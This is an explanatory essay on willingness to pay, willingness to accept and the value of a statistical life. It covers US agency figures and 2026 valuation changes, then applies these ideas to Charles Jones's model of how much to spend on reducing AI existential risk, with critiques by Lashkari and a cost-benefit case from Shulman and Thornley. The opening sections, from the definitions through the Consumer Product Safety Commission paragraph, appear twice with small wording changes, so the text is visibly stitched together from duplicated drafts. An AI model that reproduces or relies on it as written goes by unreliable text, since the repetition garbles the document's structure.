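# Willingness to pay for catastrophic risk reduction, and how it depends on who is entitled to safety

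## What do willingness to pay, willingness to accept and the value of a statistical life measure?

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for forgoing a benefit or bearing a harm. Economists use both to put a money value on things that nobody sells, such as clean air or a slightly lower chance of dying this year. Governments have used such values for decades when weighing safety rules. In 2025, the economist Charles Jones used the method to estimate how much the United States should spend on lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe.

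A parking space at work shows the difference between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, which is whether the person starts with the space. Someone without a space might pay up to $40 a month for one. If that person were given the space for free, the least they would accept to give it up might also be $40 a month, or it might be $70.

A change can be for the better or for the worse, and either can be measured by willingness to pay or willingness to accept, which makes four cases. The table is adapted from *Contingent valuation method*, a handbook chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on valuing things that have no market.

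| | The person's right is to the situation before the change | The person's right is to the situation after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **The change is a gain** | WTP to get it | WTA to go without it |
| **The change is a loss** | WTA to bear it | WTP to avoid it |

Each column implies a property right. If a person has a right to the original situation, whoever makes it worse owes them compensation, and the relevant amount is their WTA. If they are entitled only to the new, worse situation, they have to pay to avoid it, and the relevant amount is their WTP.

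The definitions are exact. Let u(M, Q) be the person's utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how much the person prefers them, where M is income and Q is, say, the quality of the air. Suppose the air improves from Q₀ to Q₁. WTP for the improvement is the payment that leaves the person exactly as well off as before:

u(M − WTP, Q₁) = u(M, Q₀)

WTA for going without the improvement is the sum that makes the person exactly as well off as the cleaner air would have done:

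u(M + WTA, Q₀) = u(M, Q₁)

The two sums need not be equal. A person's WTP cannot exceed what they have or can borrow, but the equation for WTA has no such limit.

### From a small risk to ten million dollars

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

The formula takes a few lines. Say a person has a probability p of dying this year and c dollars to spend, and gets utility u(c) from being alive with that money. Set the utility of being dead at zero, which ignores any wish to leave money to heirs. Then

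expected utility = (1 − p) × u(c)

A small cut in the risk, Δp, raises expected utility by Δp × u(c). Paying x dollars for it lowers expected utility by about (1 − p) × u′(c) × x, where u′(c) is the marginal utility of money, meaning the extra utility from one more dollar. At the most the person would pay, the gain and the loss cancel out. Solving for x and dividing by Δp gives

VSL = x / Δp = u(c) / [(1 − p) × u′(c)] ≈ u(c) / u′(c)

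The last step holds because the yearly risk of death is small for most people, so 1 − p is close to one. The VSL is the utility of living divided by the marginal utility of money. For someone with many years ahead, the numerator is the utility of their whole remaining life.

The formula implies that richer people have a higher VSL, because an extra dollar means less to them and because life with more to spend has a higher utility. It also implies that willingness to pay and willingness to accept should be about equal for a small enough change in risk. For example, a person who would pay $100 to remove a tiny risk should want about $100 to take on another of the same size. Experiments can test this prediction, which assumes that people behave as the formula describes.

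*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the standard worked example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, this would prevent one expected death, and the group would pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million for it. Jones also starts from $10 million.

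No member of the group in this example has agreed to die for $10 million or offered that sum to stay alive, and nobody knows who the one person is. EPA states that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The risk reductions from its rules are small, up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The name "value of a statistical life" can still be misread as the price of a particular person's life, and the agency once proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction", expressed in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. On that scale the $10 million becomes $10, which sounds much less like the price of a life. The arithmetic is unchanged, but the smaller unit makes it clearer that the evidence concerns small risks and that using the rate for a large one is an extrapolation.

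### How economists estimate it

Most of the evidence comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need similar skills, and economists use statistical methods to isolate the part of the wage associated with the risk. If roofers' yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000 higher than that of comparable workers, and they earn $1,000 a year more because of it, the implied VSL is again $10 million. Economists can use purchases in the same way, and EPA gives smoke detectors and optional safety equipment in cars as examples.

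The legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill points out in his 2021 essay *Willingness to Pay* that the risk premium in a market wage depends on the preferences of the marginal employee, the last one the employer has to attract, rather than those of the average employee. If marginal employees are systematically poorer than the rest of the population, a VSL estimated from wages is not a population average and, by the formula above, would be too low.

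The extra wage for a dangerous job compensates the worker for bearing a risk, so it appears to belong with the WTA cases in the table. Agencies use it as a WTP anyway. This is harmless if WTP and WTA coincide for small risks, as the formula predicts, but much less so if they don't.

The other method is to ask people. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe something that isn't sold, such as a programme to lower the risk of a disease. They explain who would provide it and how people would pay, remind respondents that they could spend the money on other things, and then ask how much they would pay. OECD traces the idea to 1947 and the first application, on outdoor recreation, to 1963. The method spread after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when an expert panel appointed by a US government agency concluded that careful surveys could produce estimates reliable enough for courts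 to use in assessing the damage. A 2011 bibliography lists over 7,500 entries from more than 130 countries.

Surveys are particularly weak at valuing risks of death because people find small probabilities hard to grasp. Suppose respondents hear both "1 in 100,000" and "5 in 100,000" as "a very small risk" and offer $100 to remove either. The same people's answers then imply a VSL of $10 million in one version of the questionnaire and $2 million in the other. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. It is one of three reasons why the economist Jerry Hausman dismissed the whole method in 2012, writing that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number". The OECD replies that some of the anomalies first found in surveys have since turned up in real markets too. This is a fair defence of surveys relative to other methods, but it does not make their estimates more consistent.

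EPA's default value of a statistical life goes back to a 1997 report to Congress, which used 21 wage studies and five survey studies.

### The figures US agencies use

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revises its value of a statistical life every year. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million for risk changes in 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars. It also converts the central estimate into a value per year of life, for rules that lengthen lives by a known amount. At a 3% discount rate, a 40-year-old has 23.1 discounted years left, so the value per year is about $611,000.

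The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses almost the same value. The current version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The agreement between the HHS and DOT figures reflects similar starting points and similar updating more than independent confirmation. HHS started from a literature review whose midpoint was $9.0 million in 2013 dollars, and DOT started from guidance it issued in 2013. Both have since raised their numbers for inflation and real income, but neither ran a new study of what Americans now pay for safety. The HHS range, whose top is more than three times its bottom, is a better guide to the uncertainty in these estimates.

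EPA's default value of a statistical life remains $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts are supposed to update to the year of the analysis. In the *Independent* news report *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*, Lubin cites a figure of around $11.7 million from the *New York Times*. Inflation alone would raise the default to roughly that amount.

In early 2026, two agencies changed how they assign a monetary value to the risk of death, but neither change was a new estimate of what people are willing to pay to reduce that risk.

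The smaller change was at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In 2024 it adopted guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to a single value for all ages. Of the reasons given in the Federal Register notice (2026), the strongest seems to me to be the thin evidence for doubling, which came from a handful of survey studies, half of them from outside the United States. The notice also says that no other agency doubled the value, and that under the guidance the value of protecting someone would have halved on their eighteenth birthday. The Commission also worried that it would appear to be inflating benefits to get the rules it wanted.

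## What do willingness to pay, willingness to accept and the value of a statistical life measure?

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for forgoing a benefit or bearing a harm. Economists use both to put a money value on things that nobody sells, such as clean air, a quiet street or a slightly lower chance of dying this year. Governments have used such values for decades to evaluate safety rules. In 2025, the economist Charles Jones used the same method to estimate how much the United States should spend on lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe.

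Someone without a parking space at work might be willing to pay up to $40 a month for one. If they were given the space for free, their willingness to accept, which is the least they would take to give it up, might also be $40 a month, or it might be $70. The two measures differ only in whether the person already has the space.

Willingness to pay and willingness to accept can each apply to a change for the better or for the worse, which makes four cases. The table adapts one from *Contingent valuation method*, a handbook chapter by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on valuing things that have no market.

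| | The person's right is to the situation before the change | The person's right is to the situation after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The change is a gain | WTP to get it | WTA to go without it |
| The change is a loss | WTA to bear it | WTP to avoid it |

Each column assumes a property right. If a person has a right to the original situation, whoever makes it worse owes them compensation, and the relevant measure is WTA. If the person is entitled only to the new, worse situation, they must pay to avoid it, and the measure is WTP.

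The definitions are exact. Let u(M, Q) be the person's utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how much the person prefers them, where M is income and Q is, say, the quality of the air. Suppose the air improves from Q₀ to Q₁. WTP for the improvement is the payment that leaves the person exactly as well off as before:

u(M − WTP, Q₁) = u(M, Q₀)

WTA for going without the improvement is the sum that makes the person exactly as well off as the cleaner air would have done:

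u(M + WTA, Q₀) = u(M, Q₁)

WTP and WTA need not be equal. A person's WTP cannot exceed what they have or can borrow, but the equation for WTA has no such limit.

### From a small risk to ten million dollars

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

The formula takes a few lines. Say a person has a probability p of dying this year and c dollars to spend, and gets utility u(c) from being alive with that money. Set the utility of being dead at zero, which ignores any wish to leave money to heirs. Then

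expected utility = (1 − p) × u(c)

A small cut in the risk, Δp, raises expected utility by Δp × u(c). Paying x dollars for it lowers expected utility by about (1 − p) × u′(c) × x, where u′(c) is the marginal utility of money, meaning the extra utility from one more dollar. At the most the person would pay, the gain and the loss cancel out. Solving for x and dividing by Δp gives

VSL = x / Δp = u(c) / [(1 − p) × u′(c)] ≈ u(c) / u′(c)

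The last step holds because most people's yearly risk of death is small, so 1 − p is close to one. The VSL is then the utility of living divided by the marginal utility of money. For someone with many years ahead, the numerator is the utility of their whole remaining life.

Richer people therefore have a higher VSL, because an extra dollar means less to them and because life with more to spend has a higher utility. The formula also implies that willingness to pay and willingness to accept are about equal for a small enough change in risk, so a person who would pay $100 to remove a tiny risk should want about $100 to take on another of the same size. Experiments can test whether people behave as the formula predicts.

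*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the standard worked example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones also starts from $10 million.

The $10 million in this example is a rate for small changes in risk, not a price on anyone's life. Nobody knows who the one person is, and no member of the group has agreed to die for $10 million or offered that sum to stay alive. EPA states that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Its rules reduce risk by small amounts, ranging up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The term "value of a statistical life" can still be misread as the price of a life, and the agency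 once proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction", expressed in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. On that scale the $10 million becomes $10. The arithmetic is the same, but the smaller unit makes it clearer that the evidence concerns small risks and that applying the rate to a large risk is an extrapolation.

### How economists estimate it

Most of the evidence comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need similar skills, and economists use statistical methods to estimate how much of the wage is due to the risk. If roofers' yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000 higher than that of comparable workers, and they earn $1,000 a year more because of it, the implied VSL is again $10 million. Economists can also use purchases of safety products, such as the smoke detectors and optional car safety equipment that EPA mentions.

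In his 2021 essay *Willingness to Pay*, the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill points out that the risk premium in a market wage depends on the marginal employee, the last one the employer has to attract, and not on the average one. If marginal employees are systematically poorer than the rest of the population, a wage-based VSL is no longer an average and, by the formula above, would be too low.

Agencies treat this figure as a WTP, but the wage premium seems to belong with the WTA cases in the table, because a worker who takes extra money for a dangerous job is accepting compensation for bearing a risk. Treating it as a WTP is harmless if WTP and WTA are equal for small risks, as the formula predicts, but much less so if they differ.

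The other method is to ask people. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a change that people cannot buy, such as a programme that would lower the risk of a disease. They explain who would provide it and how people would pay, remind respondents what else they could do with their money, and then ask how much they would pay. The OECD traces the idea to 1947 and the first application, on outdoor recreation, to 1963. The method spread after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when a US government agency convened an expert panel. The panel concluded that careful surveys could produce estimates reliable enough for legal proceedings over environmental damage. A 2011 bibliography lists over 7,500 entries from more than 130 countries.

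Surveys are especially weak at valuing risks of death because people find small probabilities hard to grasp. Suppose respondents hear both "1 in 100,000" and "5 in 100,000" as "a very small risk" and offer $100 to remove either. The same people's answers then imply a VSL of $10 million in one version of the questionnaire and $2 million in the other. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. This problem and the gap between WTP and WTA were among the reasons the economist Jerry Hausman dismissed the whole method in 2012, writing that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number". The OECD responds that some of the anomalies first found in surveys have since turned up in real markets too, which is a fair defence of surveys relative to other methods but doesn't make their estimates more consistent.

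EPA's default value of a statistical life goes back to a 1997 report to Congress, which used 26 studies, 21 based on wages and five on surveys.

### The figures US agencies use

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revises its value of a statistical life every year. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million for risk changes in 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars. It also gives a value per year of life, for rules whose effects are measured in life years. At a 3% discount rate, a 40-year-old has 23.1 discounted years left, so each discounted year is valued at about $611,000.

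The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses almost the same value. The current version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The HHS and DOT figures are close mainly because the agencies started from similar values and updated them in similar ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. HHS started from a literature review whose midpoint was $9.0 million in 2013 dollars, and DOT started from guidance it issued in 2013. Both have since raised their figures for inflation and real income, but neither based its latest figure on a new study of what Americans pay for safety. The top of the HHS range is more than three times the bottom, and that spread is a better guide to how uncertain the value is.

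EPA's default remains $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts have to update to the year of the analysis. Lubin, in *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*, a news report in the *Independent*, cites a figure of around $11.7 million from the *New York Times*. Adjusting the default for inflation alone gives roughly the same figure.

In early 2026, two agencies changed how they assign a monetary value to the risk of death, but neither change was a new estimate of what people will pay to reduce that risk.

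In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to a single value for all ages. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the support for doubling came from a few survey studies, none about product safety, and other agencies used one value for everyone. Under the guidance, the value of protecting someone would also have halved on their eighteenth birthday. The Commission also worried that it would appear to be inflating benefits to get the rules it wanted.

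EPA's change was much larger. In the economic analysis for a January 2026 rule on emissions from gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particulate matter, the tiny airborne particles that studies link to early death. EPA says earlier analyses gave the public a false sense of precision. They reported single figures where the science supported less precision, and they often used a national average benefit per ton of pollution, although the harm from a ton depends on where it lands and who breathes it. EPA lists the valuation of mortality itself among the uncertainties. It will continue to count tons of emissions, and will not resume putting a money value on the health benefits until it is confident enough in the modelling.

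In the same document, EPA estimates the turbine rule's net savings to industry at $34 million to $87 million (present value, at a 3% discount rate). For health, it reports the change in nitrogen oxide emissions, from an increase of up to 88 tons in 2027 to a decrease of up to 296 tons in 2032, and describes the illnesses these emissions contribute to, but gives no dollar value. EPA did not change the VSL, but it removed the estimate of deaths that it would have multiplied by the VSL. According to the agency, benefits of this kind had made up most or all of the monetised benefits of many air rules.

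W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's system for valuing health risks, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, objects that uncertainty has always been part of regulatory analysis. EPA's reply, as Lubin reports it, is that leaving out a dollar figure does not mean ignoring the harm. Mondaq's legal commentary *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) adds that the Clean Air Act never told the agency to weigh industry's costs against monetised health benefits, so the legal test for a rule is unchanged, which limits what the change can do. Within the analysis, though, the critics have the stronger argument, because omitting a benefit has the same effect on the total as valuing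 it at zero. According to a hostile commentary, Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), by August EPA had extended the practice to other pollutants and had stopped estimating the number of lives saved at all. If an agency took the same view of AI, where there is no record of past catastrophes to estimate from, it would have nothing to enter on the benefit side.

### Cost-benefit analysis and the default entitlement

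Cost-benefit analysis adds up what a policy is worth to the people it helps and compares the total with what the policy costs. To value prevented deaths, an agency estimates how many statistical lives a rule is expected to save and multiplies that number by the VSL, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains. Suppose a rule costs $300 million a year and prevents 40 expected deaths. The benefit is $564 million at the central HHS VSL, so the rule passes, but $264 million at the low VSL, so it fails.

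A policy passes the test if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. EPA acknowledges that the test leaves out who wins and who loses, and treats it as one input among several. Presidential orders require the analysis for major rules, which are those with an economic effect of $100 million or more. Most environmental statutes do not require it, and some forbid it.

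The standing objection to willingness to pay is that the rich will pay more for the same benefit, so counting dollars can favour a policy that does less good. Bar-Gill compares two Americans at the 70th and 30th percentiles of wealth, the richer of whom has 14.7 times as much as the poorer. If an analyst asks each what they would pay, the richer person's preferred policy can win even though the other policy would create more utility. DOT does account for income when it values travel time, using a higher rate for air passengers than for intercity bus passengers. For deaths, agencies partly avoid the problem by applying one average VSL to everyone.

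An average VSL does not determine who has to pay whom. Suppose a workshop's fumes put a neighbour at a small risk. A filter would cost the workshop $150 a year. The neighbour would pay at most $100 a year to be rid of the fumes, but would want at least $200 a year to put up with them.

If the workshop has the right to emit, the neighbour would have to buy the $150 filter to stop the fumes but will pay only $100, so the fumes continue. If the neighbour has the right to clean air, the workshop must either pay the neighbour $200 or fit the filter for $150, so it fits the filter. The risk, the filter and the two parties are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the default entitlement, the rule that sets who has the right before any bargain. With AI, the choice is between a public right to be free of the risk and a developer's right to impose it.

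The result depends on the gap between $100 and $200. If the neighbour had named $100 both times, the fumes would have continued under either rule, and the entitlement would have determined only whether the neighbour was paid $100 for them or nothing.

US agencies mostly use willingness to pay (WTP). The 2003 guidance from the White House budget office, which Bar-Gill quotes, measures a benefit by what individuals would give up to enjoy it, which treats the public as having to buy the benefit. Bar-Gill also uses WTP throughout, but he allows in a footnote that willingness to accept (WTA) may be more appropriate when a policy takes away an entitlement.

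## How is a value of life turned into a budget for AI safety?

To turn the VSL into a budget, an economist also needs to know the size of the risk and how much of it each dollar removes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assigns values to all three and calculates what share of gross domestic product (GDP) the United States should spend each year to lower the chance that AI kills everyone.

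The figures below come from the March 2025 working paper. Jones's August 2025 slides use the same parameters and simulation results. The abstract of the chapter Jones later published repeats the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

### The rough sum and the Covid comparison

If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. That is more than US GDP per head, which is about $85,000 a year. The $10 million covers all the years a person has left, perhaps 40, so it makes sense to spread the payment over time. Jones suggests spending 5% to 10% of income a year if the catastrophe would come within the next 10 to 20 years. Economists estimated the $10 million figure from risks much smaller than 1%, and it may be too high for larger risks because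 people can't pay more than they have.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high as Covid's. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If 4% of GDP was a reasonable response to Covid, a similar sum might be reasonable for AI.

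Jones relies little on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. An earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow put society's WTP to avoid the pandemic at 28% of GDP, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) adds in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else too, so other countries can benefit without paying. The Covid figure shows that people give up a lot when their own lives are at stake, but it is weaker evidence of what a nation would pay to protect the world.

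### The model

The rough estimate is the value of eliminating the risk entirely. Nobody knows how to do that at any price, so Jones builds a model in which spending removes only part of the risk.

One person stands for the whole population. They have income y, spend x on reducing the risk and consume the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If they survive, the rest of their life is worth V in utility, which they discount by a factor β because it lies in the future. They choose x to maximise

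u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

At the best x, the utility lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the utility gained from the lower risk:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

In the model, the person who bears the risk also pays to reduce it. The model does not include AI developers, so it does not cover whether they should pay.

Let s be the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. Then the condition becomes

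s / (1 − s) = η × δ × βV / (u′(c) × c)

The left side of the equation is safety spending relative to consumption. On the right, η is the elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and δ is the risk. The last factor is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption. Consumption per person was $56,000 in 2023, so a value of $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption.

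Jones first tries numbers meant to be low: an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of 180. Their product is 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP. An elasticity of 0.01 means that raising spending by 1% would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. Jones calls this seemingly modest effect plausible but offers no evidence for it.

For the full results, the model needs a curve that relates spending to risk:

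δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α sets how fast spending removes that share. Few people have an intuition about α, so Jones replaces it with ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed (φ = 0.5). Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part (ξ = 0.5), lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Any catastrophe would come after ten years (T = 10). People discount the future at about 1% a year and give no weight to future generations. An extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much (θ = 2). The values for φ and ξ are at or near the middle of the ranges that Jones considers possible, and are not measurements.

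### What the model recommends

With these parameters, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones then changes one parameter at a time:

| Case | Spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk left (%) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 | 0.275 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 | 0.207 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 | 0.268 |
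| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 | 0.058 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39 | 0.701 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 | 0.074 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 | 0.237 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 | 0.207 |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 |
| Catastrophe after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 | 0.209 |
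| Catastrophe after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 | 0.234 |

Spending is above 5% of GDP in every row. In the last row, Jones counts as many future people as there are in the present population and values each future life at twice that of the average living American, who is about 40 and has already lived half a life. This has the same effect as tripling the value of life.

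Halving either the risk or the value of life gives 8.3%, because the two enter the formula only as a product, which also includes the removable share φ. Someone who believes in a 5% risk of which a tenth is removable should therefore spend exactly as much as someone who believes in a 1% risk of which half is removable. People who agree about the danger from AI can still disagree on the budget if one of them thinks that little can be done.

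Most of the difference between the quick calculation's 1.8% and the full model's 15.8% comes from the assumed effectiveness of spending. The quick calculation uses an elasticity of 0.01, while the full model's baseline implies 0.275, which is 27 times as high. The other two factors are lower in the full model. The remaining risk is 0.67% instead of 1%. The value of life falls from 180 years of consumption to about 120 because a 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the catastrophe comes. It falls further, to about 100, because someone who has given up 15.8% of their income values each remaining dollar more. Multiplying 0.275 × 0.67% × 100 gives about 0.19, which corresponds to spending 15.8% of income.

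The model can also recommend spending nothing. Write WTP for the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. At baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of a year's GDP. Jones shows that the best budget is zero when, approximately,

ξ × T × WTP < 1

At baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. If the risk were 0.1%, or if spending were five times less effective, the left side would fall below one and the best budget would be zero.

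The model's recommended budget drops abruptly to zero as spending becomes less effective. It is 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, but zero if that would remove less than about 15%. Present evidence is too weak to distinguish 20% from 15%.

The simulations show the same abruptness. Jones runs the model 10 million times, drawing each uncertain parameter uniformly from a range: a risk between 0% and 2%, a removable share between 0 and 1, ξ between 0 and 0.99, a value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and a catastrophe 5 to 20 years away. Average spending is 8.1% of GDP. The best budget is at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so fewer than one run in fifty falls in between. If one future generation counts, the average rises to 18.4% and the share of zeros falls to 15.0%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average is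 20.7% and the share of zeros is 12.8%.

### A problem with the costs

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the rough calculation. If removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, removing a third of that risk is worth about $33,000. The baseline policy costs 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years, or about $134,000. That is about four times what the policy is worth, so it should not come out as the best one.

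The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The country pays the share s in each of the T years, and the risk curve gives the reduction in risk from all T years of spending. But the model measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption and compares it with the cost of only one year's payment. At baseline, this makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. The August slides use the same formula.

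If ten years of spending counts as ten years of cost, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes approximately

ξ × WTP < 1

At baseline the left side is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best budget is zero. Removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP, but spending a full year's GDP removes only half of it, so the country would get safety worth 30% of what it spent. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The simulations have the same problem, so they overstate spending. With the correction, more than a third of the runs would give a budget of zero.

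The case for spending survives the correction, but it needs either a larger risk or cheaper safety. With the other baseline parameters unchanged, spending starts to pay once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, one of the median answers in the researchers' survey, the corrected model recommends 8.3% of GDP a year. (This matches the row for a 0.5% risk, because a risk five times as high and a value of life a tenth as large give half the baseline product.)

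Safety could also be cheaper than Jones's curve implies. On that curve, the first billion dollars removes only twice as much risk as the last billion of a programme costing a year's GDP. If researchers funded the most promising work first, the ratio would be much higher. The quick calculation allows for this because it assumes an elasticity rather than a curve. Corrected for ten years of payments, it gives 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion.

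### Lashkari's doubts

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's paper at the conference where Jones presented it. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions most of its inputs.

The probabilities are open to doubt because they come mainly from the researchers' survey. People who estimate small probabilities tend to be overconfident, to be swayed by the wording of the question, and to judge an event more likely if an example comes easily to mind. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the survey was slanted, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who objects that many of its questions take the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Errors in the probabilities matter more after the correction to the costs, since a risk of 1%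 and a risk of 5% now lead to opposite recommendations.

Lashkari has a similar doubt about effectiveness. With an elasticity of 0.01, a person should pay about 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000. The baseline calibration has them pay 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. Lashkari's slides put two question marks over the 0.01. Lashkari also asks whether safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies build AI. If the main way to lower the risk is to build more slowly, people give up some benefits or wait longer for them, and a research budget does not include that loss.

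Lashkari also asks whether it is right to use a single probability when nobody knows what it is. Many people are averse to ambiguity: they prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds. A common way to model this is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. Ambiguity aversion alone doesn't determine whether to spend more or less, because both the risk and the effect of spending are unknown. The worst case for the risk is that it is high, which favours more spending, but the money may also achieve nothing in the worst case, which favours less.

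Jones responds to uncertainty with the simulations already in the paper, which show that large budgets do not depend on one favorable choice of parameters. The simulations are less convincing as an answer to Lashkari, because they replace unknown odds with known ones. In them, a risk of 0.1% is as likely as a risk of 1.9%, and spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove 90% of the removable risk as 10%. Someone who suspects that money can do very little about AI risk would not accept those odds. The average of 8.1% is also not a recommended budget, because each run finds the best spending for someone who already knows the parameters. Averaging those results is different from finding the one budget a government should choose without knowing them.

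### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion without such a model. They are arguing mainly with longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. A prominent longtermist argument is that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because future generations would never exist. Shulman and Thornley object that voters would never accept the extreme sacrifices this would justify today for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that governments can justify spending much more than they do now by counting only the deaths of people alive today.

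The calculation starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion. The average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

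In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they expect, lower the chance of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, and that share alone exceeds the cost.

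They chose most of these inputs to make the test hard to pass. With the estimates they consider better (a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point cut in risk), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

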